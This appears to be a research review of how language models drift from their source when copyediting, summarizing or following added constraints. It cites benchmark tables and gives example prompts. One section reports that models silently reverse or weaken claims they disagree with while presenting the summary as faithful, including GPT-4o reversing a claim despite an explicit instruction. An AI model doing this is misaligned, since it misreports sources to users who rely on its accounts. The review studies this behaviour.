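| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
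| Qwen3 235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5 | 73.0 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 |

Some of the failures look like displacement. One programming task specified a function's name, and a constraint required the word "close" in the function or variable names. Gemini 2.5 Flash put the word in the function's name. The logic was correct, but calls to the specified name would fail. An editor could make the same kind of mistake by replacing "pump" with "device" inside a product's name.

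Other failures look like simple mistakes. In one math problem, Claude correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but then added these up to 86 instead of 122. The wrong total didn't help it satisfy any of the constraints.

About half of the loss in math can also be explained without the added requirements. Qi and colleagues reworded the problems to match the length of the constrained versions, but added no requirements. Six models failed 5.4% of these problems on average, compared with 10.6% of the constrained versions. The loss from rewording is too large to ignore, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. The test starts with problems the model has already solved, some of them probably by luck, so changing the prompt can only lower the score.

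Qi and colleagues also measured seven models' attention to the constraints as the models solved math problems. At each step, they found the smallest set of tokens that received half of the model's attention. They then divided the constraints' share of those tokens by the constraints' share of the whole text. If the constraints make up 20% of the text but 40% of the most attended tokens, the score is 2.

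Failed answers had higher scores for attention to the constraints than successful ones, and the gap widened toward the end of the answer. This fits the idea that constraints draw the model away from the task. But it doesn't show that attention to the constraints caused the failures, because a model might also attend more to its instructions when an answer is already going wrong.

Telling models which goal mattered more barely helped. A prompt that ranked solving the problem correctly above following the constraints changed the six models' math scores by between −1.2 and +2.8 points. If confusion about the main goal were the main problem, stating the priority should have made more difference.

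In *SciMIF*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of starting with solved tasks. They added requirements, such as rules about units, answer formats and capital letters, to 2,527 science questions and checked that the reference answers remained valid. In most of the five fields, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B were generally more accurate on the original questions than on the constrained ones. Many questions received several requirements at once, so overload could also explain the lower accuracy.

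Shen and colleagues found that answers following all the requirements were slightly more likely to be correct, with correlations from 0.01 to 0.21 across six models. If following the requirements made models get the science wrong more often, the correlation should be negative. The result is only weak evidence against this, because easy questions probably make it easier to get both right.

One physics answer shows how a single formatting rule can change what a text says. The question asked for the possible range of a resistance R in a circuit whose power source had an internal resistance r of 0.1 ohms. The answer had to be in lowercase, which removed the distinction between R and r. Its final line therefore gave a range of 1.9 to 9.9 ohms for r, the question's symbol for the internal resistance. Shen and colleagues treat the answer as scientifically correct, and a reader could work out what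 it meant.

### Editing code by another model

In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether models impose their own preferences by keeping the requested edit the same and varying who had written the code. They took functions from real projects in the programming language Rust, had five models write their own versions, and kept the versions that passed the projects' tests. Each model then made the same change that the project's developers had made, both in its own code and in the other models' code.

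The table shows the average size of the edits. On each task, 0 is the smallest edit that any of the five models made and 1 is the largest.

| Editor | Its own code | Other models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.38 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.25 | 0.27 to 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.32 to 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

The four open models made smaller edits to their own code than to code they hadn't written in 14 of 16 comparisons, seven of which were statistically significant. Claude Haiku showed no such pattern. Some of the extra edits were plainly unnecessary. For instance, Olmo 3 7B renamed the variable "tmp_dir" to "td" in a function that Qwen wrote.

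The wording of the request can't explain why it mattered who wrote the code. A preference for the editor's own style could explain it. A simpler possibility is that a model copying unfamiliar code may replace an unusual name with one to which it assigns a higher probability, without treating the new name as an improvement. The comparisons also cover different sets of functions, because the models didn't all succeed in writing the same ones.

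In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, a system prompt that asked for the smallest possible edit did not consistently make the edits smaller. In the bug-fixing experiments by Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, a preservation clause helped every model. Those bugs needed changes on at most two lines, while Zhong and colleagues asked for changes from real projects, in functions of 20 to 200 lines. It may be harder for a model to judge how small such an edit can be.

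Training was more effective. Zhong and colleagues rewarded Olmo 3 7B for small edits that also passed the tests, which roughly halved the size of its edits. The trained model also passed the tests more often, except on code that Olmo 3 7B had written.

These results don't directly show what happens to prose, or even to code written by people, because a model wrote every function in the experiment. The same habit could explain why different models moved the student essays toward a common style, and why models tend to make a text more formal when asked to make it harder to read. A proper test would have models make the same correction to essays by people, by other models and by themselves. If the habit does carry over to prose, it may do more damage there, because replacing a word in a sentence can change the claim, while renaming a variable throughout a function doesn't change what the program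 does.

### Sources that contradict what the model believes

The clearest evidence of a competing goal comes from a task with almost no instructions. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize documents in one sentence. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each about 264 words long and presented as the findings of a large research collaboration. The documents in a pair differed only in their central claim. In one pair, one document concluded that mRNA vaccines do not alter DNA, and the other concluded that COVID-19 vaccines alter it permanently.

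A faithful summary reported the claim as the document stated it. A summary could also add a separate note that the claim was false and still count as faithful. A model judge made these decisions, and on a sample of 100 summaries its verdicts always matched the majority of five human raters. The measure of interest is a gap:

gap = faithful summaries of claims the model accepts (%) − faithful summaries of claims it rejects (%)

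The gap was positive for all 22 model versions tested, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. It averaged 30.7 points for safety topics (health and scientific misinformation, and social stereotypes), 16.8 for mathematics and plain facts, and −0.4 for contested topics such as politics and open scientific questions. The models therefore tended to override a source when they had a strong prior about its claim, even if the claim was only a wrong answer to a math problem.

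Zahraei and colleagues then added an instruction to "report ONLY what the document states" and to leave out the model's own knowledge, opinion or judgment. For claims the model rejected, the last two columns of the table show the percentage of summaries that were faithful before and after this addition.

| Model | Gap, safety | Gap, math and facts | Gap, contested | Faithful, plain prompt | Faithful, with instruction |
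|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 12.5 | −3.9 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.3 | 29.9 | 0.3 | 69.6 | 86.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.6 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.5 | 13.7 | 0.3 | 83.2 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 15.7 | 0.3 | 78.6 | 96.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0 | 32.7 | −0.3 | 66.7 | 75.5 |

The longer prompt made 10 of the 15 models more faithful, left one unchanged and made four less faithful. Gemma 3 12B became less faithful by the largest margin because the longer prompt also ruled out disclaimers. With the plain prompt, Gemma had often reported a prejudiced claim accurately and then noted separately that it was false. Without disclaimers, Gemma more often changed the claim itself, and its faithfulness on social stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

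The small decline in Llama 3.1 8B seems to have a different cause. In a version of the test without a system prompt, the instruction raised the model's faithfulness score from 86.8% to 88.9% on safety topics but lowered it from 98.0% to 88.9% on contested topics. The model also hedged roughly one in ten of the contested claims that it accepted, for example by writing that a study "claims" what the document said it had "confirmed". The instruction may have led the model to distance itself from the source.

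Even a model that benefits from the instruction can completely fail to follow it. GPT-4o had the instruction when it summarized a document containing the claim that nuclear radiation causes immediate death at any dose, but it wrote that the study had found "consistent evidence refuting" the claim. A fact-checker who relied on the summary would conclude that the document was accurate.

Not all unfaithful responses mislead the reader in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but more than half of its unfaithful responses to claims it rejected were refusals, which a user can at least see. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim without warning in 6.2% of the safety documents before preference training, which teaches a model to favor some answers over others, and in 46.9% afterward.

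Safety training explains part of this behavior. When Zahraei and colleagues removed safety-related examples from a smaller model's training data, its gap on safety topics fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points. Most of the gap remained, so the title's claim that alignment training causes the problem is too simple if it means only safety examples. In another experiment, they repeated the preference training with examples that favored faithful summaries, and the overall gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not check whether the model had become less safe.

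Zahraei and colleagues did not test translation or grammar correction, but another of their tests resembles light editing. Models had to extract a document's main conclusion in the document's own words. Most of the open models had smaller gaps here than when summarizing, as expected for a task close to copying, but Claude Sonnet's gap was larger, at 45.4 points.

Models may make milder changes to real documents. Seven models summarized 328 social media posts containing health misinformation. With the plain prompt, 37% to 46% of each model's summaries were unfaithful. Most of the unfaithful summaries weakened the post's claim, and almost none reversed it. The test included no matching posts with accurate claims, so it can't show how much of the weakening came from disagreement with the posts. Some of it may be ordinary attribution, since it's fairly normal to write that an anonymous post "claims"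 something.

### One instruction or many

If confusion causes drift, a single instruction that favors another goal should be enough to produce it, whereas if overload is the cause, one instruction should do little harm and faithfulness should decline as more are added. The results on beliefs clearly fit confusion, since the models changed claims even when the prompt asked only for a summary. However, the competing goal came from training, and the extra instruction reduced the problem more often than it caused it.

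Qi and colleagues tested side requirements with one constraint as well as with five. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the models solved again, averaged over 15 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

| Task | One constraint | Five constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 89.4 | 87.0 |
| Multi-fact questions | 74.0 | 68.4 |
| Code | 80.2 | 63.9 |

Adding a single constraint accounted for about four fifths of the total loss in math and in multi-fact questions, and for just over half in code. In a separate math test, the models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords from their earlier answers. Performance fell mostly over the first five keywords and was fairly stable after that. On average, the models met more than 94% of the keyword requirements but solved 84% of the problems. If the models had been running out of capacity, they should have kept getting worse and started to miss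 keywords too.

This is evidence against overload as the main cause in math, but it doesn't show that added instructions confuse the model about its main goal. The single constraints were compatible with the task, and rewording a problem without adding a constraint also hurt performance. In code, performance fell further with five constraints, so overload is more plausible there, but each extra constraint is also another chance to break something specific, like a function's name.

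A cleaner experiment would compare three versions of the same editing request, each with one added sentence. The first would add neutral background, the second a compatible rule about headings, and the third an instruction that favors a different goal, such as making the text more engaging. If added instructions confuse the model about its main goal, the third version should do the most damage, and the altered claims should tend to sound more exciting. If they overload the model instead, the second and third versions should do similar damage, because each adds one instruction.

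The experiment by Belem and colleagues on scientific sentences comes closest to this. A single request for a news style increased distortion, and Claude and Gemini leaned toward the conventions of science journalism.

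## Why might reasoning lead a model to add or drop material?

A reasoning trace could cause drift in two ways. As the trace grows, the user's instructions become a smaller and more distant part of the text the model works from, so they may have less influence on the answer. The model may also infer or invent something in the trace and then include it in the output.

Suppose a model in thinking mode has to correct the clinic's paragraph without changing anything else. If that restriction has lost its influence, the model may reword sentences that were fine. The same loss of influence should weaken any instruction, even one about commas. If the model instead reasons that the pump probably delivers insulin, it may write "insulin pump". A reader should be able to find additions of this kind in the reasoning trace.

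There is some evidence that reasoning can lead a model to add material and to drop it, but the effects are usually modest when researchers switch thinking on and off in the same model. The largest gaps between reasoning models and ordinary ones more likely come from differences in training.

### Reasoning about the rules and then breaking them

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested models on two collections of requests. IFEval has 541 requests, each with one to three rules that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. ComplexBench has 1,150 requests whose rules can depend on one another, so breaking one rule can mean breaking several. The models either answered directly or followed a prompt to think step by step about the rules first. The table shows the percentage of rules that each of six models followed.

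| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, step by step | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

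Prompting models to reason lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of 14 models and the ComplexBench scores of all of them. Built-in reasoning caused smaller drops than the prompt caused in most models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than a point on each test in thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored at most two points below DeepSeek-V3.

Li and colleagues read through the cases where reasoning changed the result and found four recurring patterns:

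- Reasoning helped with format and structure, such as producing valid JSON.
- It helped with exact wording. Claude had to end a cover letter with a phone number and nothing else. It added a period when it answered directly, but left the period out after reasoning about the rule.
- It hurt when the model planned the content and neglected simple rules, such as a word limit.
- It hurt when the model added something helpful that broke a rule, such as English text in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

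The last pattern is the closest to drift, since the model adds material that nobody requested.

Some of the failures are doubtful. In one example, Claude wrote an Italian haiku that met every rule, but it was marked as a failure because the reasoning above the poem contained commas. In another, the only comma in an advertisement was in a sentence Claude had copied from the user's request. Li and colleagues say they scored only the answers, so it is unclear how often the reasoning itself caused a failure.

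They also measured attention to the rules in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o marked the words in each prompt that stated a rule. For every token of the answer, the researchers averaged the model's attention to those words across its layers, then compared the two conditions:

attention drop = average attention to the rules when answering directly − average attention after reasoning

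Attention dropped in most cases, partly because a reasoning trace adds tokens that share the same total attention. A model that spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens would give each of them 0.5%, but after a 600-token trace it would give each only 0.125%. However, the drop was larger when reasoning turned a success into a failure than when it turned a failure into a success, and the added tokens alone don't explain that difference.

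Qi and colleagues found that models attended *more* to side constraints when they got a math problem wrong, but those failures were on the main task, not the constraints. As in their study, the link with attention doesn't show what caused the failures.

Li and colleagues then tried four remedies:

- Sample answers with corrected reasoning helped some models but lowered the IFEval score of Llama 3.1 70B from 77.3 to 44.5.
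- Having the model check and revise its answer helped 11 of 14 models on IFEval but hurt 10 of 14 on ComplexBench.
- Letting the model decide whether to reason helped every model on ComplexBench, though models often chose to reason when they didn't need to.
- A separate classifier, trained for each model to predict when reasoning would help, gave the most consistent gains.

The classifier reversed most of the drop in scores, but on IFEval, 10 of 13 models still scored lower with it than when they answered directly. This comparison is rough because the classifier's scores cover only half of the prompts.

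### Repeating the rule after the reasoning

If instructions lose influence as the reasoning trace grows, models should follow them less often when traces are longer. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* with MathIF, a set of 420 math problems with one to three added rules about things like the answer's language, length or closing words. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed all the rules in only 50.7% of its answers.

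The three models that Fu and colleagues examined followed instructions less often as their reasoning traces got longer. But models also followed instructions less often on harder problems, which probably require longer reasoning. Some of the longest responses may also have reached the 16,384-token limit before the answer was complete.

Fu and colleagues therefore lengthened the reasoning by adding "Wait" each time a small DeepSeek model was about to stop. The model followed fewer of the rules as the number of additions rose from two to eight. As in the translation experiment that used the same method, the model would not have written this extra reasoning on its own.

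A better test of fading was to add "Wait" and then repeat the rules at the end of the trace. The table gives percentages for two of the three models tested.

| Model | All rules followed | All rules followed, with repetition | Correct answers | Correct answers, with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 | 21.7 | 31.7 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 59.3 | 70.0 | 63.8 |

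Repeating the rules made the text before the answer longer, yet compliance rose. Distance from the rules is therefore a better explanation than length alone, although repeating a rule also emphasizes it. The two models that improved also solved fewer problems. The third model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, hardly followed the rules any better, and its share of correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance. Most of their requests were for short pieces of writing, so the models may never have written enough reasoning for distance to matter much.

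### Planning improves and precision suffers

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran a cleaner comparison on IFEval. He gave Qwen3 models in five sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the same requests with thinking on and off. He removed the reasoning trace before scoring, so commas in it could not cause a failure.

Thinking lowered the share of requests with every rule satisfied by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. But 10% to 20% of requests changed from success to failure or the reverse, and the changes depended on the type of rule. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types into three groups:

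- Five planning rules require the model to keep track of the whole answer, for example to reach a word count or use a letter a certain number of times.
- Nine precision rules require an exact form, and a single slip breaks them. They include avoiding commas, writing only in lowercase and ending with a fixed phrase.
- Eleven rules showed no consistent effect.

The table shows how thinking changed the success rate, in percentage points. The Qwen3 row pools individual rules while the other rows average over types of rule, so the sizes of the effects aren't strictly comparable.

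| Model | Planning rules | Precision rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, five sizes | +5.3 | −8.5 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | +20.1 | −9.6 |
| Hunyuan-4B | +16.0 | −5.3 |
| Hunyuan-7B | +10.6 | −9.2 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | +16.1 | −7.4 |

Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in the first row is weak evidence by itself. Hunyuan, a separate model family from Tencent, is the better test. All four Hunyuan models showed the same pattern, even though thinking raised the overall scores of three of them.

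Models sometimes wrote longer answers after thinking, which gave them more chances to make mistakes. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss on precision rules shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. That comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it can't show exactly how much of the loss came from length.

Senthil Kumar used a program trained to judge search results to score how closely any part of a trace matched the precision rule. Traces that led to failures matched the rule slightly better than traces that led to successes, so the models had not simply overlooked it. In about half of the traces, the closest match came in the first third, so a model often considered the rule early and then wrote much more before answering.

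Some of the loss may not depend on the reasoning trace. Senthil Kumar took internal values that a model had computed while reading the prompt with thinking off. He copied them, one component at a time, into runs with thinking on that had broken a precision rule. In 52% of cases, at least one copy fixed the failure. Turning thinking on may therefore change how a model processes the prompt before it writes any reasoning. But the copied values may instead have made the model behave as if thinking were off.

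### Does preservation need planning or precision?

Light correction looks like a precision task. One of the nine precision rules is to repeat the user's request word for word, which, as Senthil Kumar notes, requires copying rather than elaboration. Light correction is much the same task, except that a few changes are allowed, and rewording a single clause is enough to fail it.

A summary needs more planning because the model has to choose which facts to include and fit them into a limited length. Thinking could help the model cover the main points but make it less likely to preserve the exact strength of a claim, such as whether a drug "may" work or does work.

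The analogy has limits. In one example from Li and colleagues, Claude repeated the user's request only after reasoning about it. They also list putting an answer in quotation marks among the tasks that reasoning improves, although it consistently made Qwen3 worse at this. When models fixed planted bugs, reasoning had no consistent effect on how much extra code they changed. That result should count for more than the analogy, because fixing bugs is closer to proofreading than avoiding commas is.

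*HalluWorld* (2026) separates questions about facts the model has in front of it from questions about what would happen next. When Claude Opus 4.6 used thinking, its error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on the first kind and rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The suggested reason is that open-ended questions give a reasoning model more opportunities to invent plausible intermediate steps.

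### Helpful additions in summaries

The best-known figures on reasoning and faithfulness come from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations. It published a comparison in 2025 in *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*. The table shows the percentage of summaries in which Vectara's own detection program found something the source didn't support.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
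|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 3.9 | R1: 14.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 1.5 | o1: 2.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 1.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 1.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B: 3.0 | QwQ-32B-Preview: 16.1 |

These models are now old, but the comparison is still useful for what R1 added. When an article described a television show without naming a country, R1 called the show South Korean. It described "plants" found in a "grow house" as cannabis. Vectara calls it "overhelping" when a model adds relevant background despite being instructed to stick to the source.

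Five people then checked 50 pairs of summaries in which the detector had flagged either R1's or V3's version, but not both. They found unsupported content in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. In 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's, the addition was benign, meaning that general knowledge or common sense supported it. The other 13 from R1 and 12 from V3 had more serious problems, so benign additions accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two models.

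The pairs were not a random sample, so these counts don't measure R1's usual error rate. Even a benign addition is drift. The plants were probably cannabis, but a reader of the summary would think the article had identified them.

### From the trace to the output

If R1's reasoning caused its additions, the same reasoning should cause additions in another model. Vectara put R1's traces into V3's prompt and told V3 to use them to write a concise summary. V3 produced unsupported summaries 3.3% of the time with the traces and 3.9% without them. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt lowered the rate to 1.5%.

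Vectara concluded that reasoning is probably not the main cause of R1's problem. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't rule out that R1 carries material from its reasoning into its output. V3 may have been better than R1 at ignoring the doubtful parts of the traces, and Vectara doesn't report how many of R1's additions first appeared in its reasoning.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared traces and answers directly. They gave small reasoning models a passage and a question about it, then used larger models to judge whether the passage supported what the small models wrote. The table gives percentages for a set of news articles.

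| Model | Answer supported | Every sentence of the trace supported | Every key step supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.4 | 6.0 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0 | 28.4 | 52.9 |

For both models, at least 61% of all responses combined a supported answer with an unsupported statement somewhere in the trace, so most invented material stayed out of the answer. The middle column is a strict measure because one unsupported sentence fails the whole trace, and some of the sentences were only transitions. The last column counts only the steps that mattered most to the answer, but its figures are also well below those for the answers.

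The unsupported statements could still lead to unfaithful answers. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on them, and the two models answered 59% and 49% of the questions unfaithfully. These rates are inflated because Nie and colleagues chose the hardest of five candidate questions each time. But the models had evidently misread parts of the passage that the first question didn't test. A full summary or rewrite covers much more of its source than the answer to one question, so it would probably expose more of these misreadings.

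Writing intermediate text can also lead a model to drop material. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared a plain prompt with eight ways of making GPT-4.1 work in stages. One source text, a guide to cutting vegetables, recommended pieces two to three inches long for cooking but allowed longer ones for eating raw.

When GPT-4.1 summarized the guide in parts and then combined the results, it gave every piece a length of two to three inches. With the plain prompt, it largely preserved the distinction between raw and cooked vegetables. When it first extracted important sentences and then summarized them, it left out the final cutting step. In both failures, the model probably relied on its own partial version of the guide and lost what that version had left out.

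### Newer models and other judges

Vectara has since introduced a harder leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The prompt forbids models to infer anything or use their own knowledge. Even so, in the first results, from around late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had unsupported content in 13.6% of its summaries. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. But the models differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from the ranking how much thinking contributed.

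A different judge produces a different ranking. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithJudge, a model judge that Vectara built because of weaknesses in existing detectors. It uses examples of unsupported content that people have marked, and it grades summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), a later version of R1 had a rate of unsupported content of 9.8%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, had 6.7%.

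In Yuan and Zhang's study, people also favored a reasoning model. They compared summaries from five systems and rated GPT-5 highest for faithfulness, at 4.42 out of 5. GPT-5 also scored lowest for conciseness, so leaving more out doesn't by itself explain its faithfulness.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, ranked GPT-5 in thinking mode first among 37 models tested in Chinese. Their faithfulness score, out of 100, covers both following instructions and staying consistent with the supplied text. They score factual accuracy separately. The table uses the full results from HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* for four models tested with and without thinking mode.

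| Model | Faithfulness, no thinking | Faithfulness, thinking | Factual accuracy, no thinking | Factual accuracy, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 96 | 92 | 64 | 73 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 88 | 84 | 57 | 60 |
| Qwen 3 | 76 | 76 | 51 | 55 |
| Grok 3 | 84 | 76 | 36 | 29 |

Thinking did not raise faithfulness for any of the models in the table, although it improved factual accuracy for three of them. This may be because reasoning helps a model recall what it learned in training, which helps with factual questions but also supplies material for overhelping. The losses in faithfulness are small, though. Every faithfulness score in the ranking is a multiple of four, so a four-point gap may represent a single test question. GPT-5 got a perfect faithfulness score, but there was no version without thinking to compare it with.

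### Reasoning itself or the model's training?

Training is the more likely cause of gaps as large as the one between R1 and V3. If written reasoning always reduced faithfulness, V3 should have become less faithful when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-5 should not have scored higher in human ratings.

Reasoning may still have a smaller effect of its own. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's thinking level from minimal to high, its faithfulness scores fell on all three kinds of text they tried, and its summaries got no closer to the human-written ones. Yuan and Zhang suggest that the model was overthinking the source instead of compressing it.

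They found no such trend when they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a thinking budget of 0, 256 or 1,024 tokens. For scientific papers, one automatic measure of faithfulness rose from 0.88 to 0.98 and then fell to 0.75, while another was highest at the largest budget. Because the two measures disagree this much, neither is strong evidence about how thinking affects faithfulness.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests whether models make things up about subjects that don't exist. Reasoning models did so more often than other models, but GPT-OSS-20B did so less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one. This suggests that the amount of reasoning doesn't fully explain the difference between the two kinds of model, although the task involves no source text and the longer reasoning traces often ran past the token limit.

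Fu and colleagues provide more direct evidence about training. They used several methods to train the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, to solve math problems, then tested each version on MathIF. The table shows how often each version followed all the rules.

| Training | All rules followed (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 16.0 |
| Imitating another model's reasoning | 7.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 |
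| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5 |

All four kinds of training made the model better at math, but the last one reduced its compliance with instructions far less than the others did. Better reasoning therefore doesn't have to come with more disregard for instructions. However, the versions may have written reasoning traces of different lengths, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of training from the effect of the reasoning itself.

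Training with rewards can also weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its answers. When Nie and colleagues rewarded the small DeepSeek model only for its answers, the average share of supported answers rose from 66.2% to 77.3%, but the reasoning traces became less faithful to the passage. When they also rewarded each supported sentence in the trace, the reasoning became more faithful, but the share of supported answers rose only to 79.8%.

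## How should a task be specified when the text must stay close to its source?

The best-supported approach is to tell the model which changes it may make and that it must leave everything else as it is. Other choices, such as dropping a persona or turning off thinking, can reasonably be expected to help, but the evidence for them is weaker. When careful wording isn't enough, software can filter a model's edits or control how it copies, and researchers have measured clear gains from both on narrow tasks.

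### Two prompts for the same copyedit

Suppose the clinic's paragraph is a short report that needs a copyedit. The prompts and the reply below are illustrations, not measured results. A user who wants to be thorough might write:

> You are an award-winning medical writer. Polish this report for our patient newsletter. Our readers are busy and often anxious, so keep the tone warm, confident and professional. Make the text clear, concise and engaging, and make sure it is accurate and free of errors.

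A model might return:

> Last spring, 40 of our patients tried the new pump. Most were happy with it, and only two felt some discomfort. Further research will show how much safer it is than the old one.

The grammar is now correct, but the reply understates the patients' pain, and its last sentence assumes the new pump is safer. The prompt included the word "accurate", but most of its other instructions gave the model reasons to change the text.

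A more restrictive prompt might be:

> Correct this report. Change only spelling, punctuation, verb agreement, and singular or plural endings. Leave every other word, every number and the order of the sentences as they are, even if the style is awkward. If anything else looks wrong, list it below the text and do not change it.

The intended result is the minimal edit, which corrects three words. The list of permitted changes and the preservation instruction have the most direct support, because both kinds of limit reduced unwanted edits in the experiments on code and grammar. The benefit of asking the model to list other problems separately is only inferred. It lets the model report a possible problem without changing the text.

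Restrictive wording can also make a model miss errors. This list covers the three errors in the report but not a missing "the". A user who doesn't know what errors a text contains could allow any correction that a grammar or spelling rule requires, then add a few sample corrections. In the grammar experiments, models caught some of the missed errors when given samples. At least one sample should show a correct sentence returned unchanged.

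### What to leave out

A copyediting prompt doesn't need a persona, a description of the readers or general praise words such as "engaging", though the case for leaving them out is mostly inferred. Asking for a news style made models overstate scientific findings, but that doesn't show how a persona affects a copyedit. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends giving Claude a role and says that even one sentence makes a difference, but it gives no figures to support this. In translation, describing the readers helped larger models find the right tone, so the description is worth keeping when the tone is supposed to change.

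Users can also drop some instructions that a model follows by default, although it then follows them less dependably. For example, Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it removed over 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding assistant, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

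One of the old instructions told Claude to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. The new prompt tells it to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". This asks Claude to preserve the existing style, so it suits heavily commented files as well as files with no comments. A copyediting equivalent would be "match the report's spelling, punctuation and tone".

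Claude Code, a widely used product, can do without most of a long prompt, but this doesn't show that the shorter prompt reduces drift. Anthropic doesn't describe what its evaluations measured, and a test of whether the code works would miss many unrequested changes.

### When two requirements conflict

Suppose the newsletter has a 30-word limit. A careful editor could shorten the report that far without losing a fact, but a model told to "be accurate and stay under 30 words" might drop the two patients in pain. The user could specify which requirement takes priority by writing "aim for 30 words, but go over the limit if you would otherwise lose a number, a complaint or a qualification".

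Recommending this kind of tie-break is an inference, because the companies advise resolving conflicts but there is little experimental evidence on ranking goals. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advises developers to state which instructions take priority, because unclear or conflicting guidance can make GPT-6 Astra stop work early. Anthropic found conflicting instructions such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments" within a single Claude Code request. Claude could generally work out what the user meant, but only after more careful reasoning.

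Ranking the goals barely changed math scores in tests by Qi and colleagues, but the side constraints in those tests didn't conflict with the math problems. A specific rule for which goal wins in a conflict also seems safer than "accuracy comes first", since a general request for accuracy made scientific summaries overgeneralize more.

### Correcting first and restyling later

Another way to avoid a conflict is to correct the report in one request and restyle it in the next. For complex tasks, Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends one prompt per instruction, or a chain in which each output becomes the next input. Anthropic says its current models handle most multistep work internally, but separate requests still help when someone needs to inspect an intermediate result. After a copyedit, for example, the user can check that only three words have changed before asking for a warmer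 tone.

The case for splitting the task into separate requests is inferred from related experiments, which had mixed results. In translation, an instruction to fix only accuracy errors preserved meaning better than a general instruction to improve the text. But damage accumulated over long chains of edits, so each extra request risks losing something. If the first newsletter version isn't right, it is probably safer to start again from the corrected report than to keep revising that version.

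Splitting is most useful when someone needs the corrected report itself. If only the newsletter version matters, the second request will replace most of the corrected sentences, so the first adds little.

### When to turn thinking off

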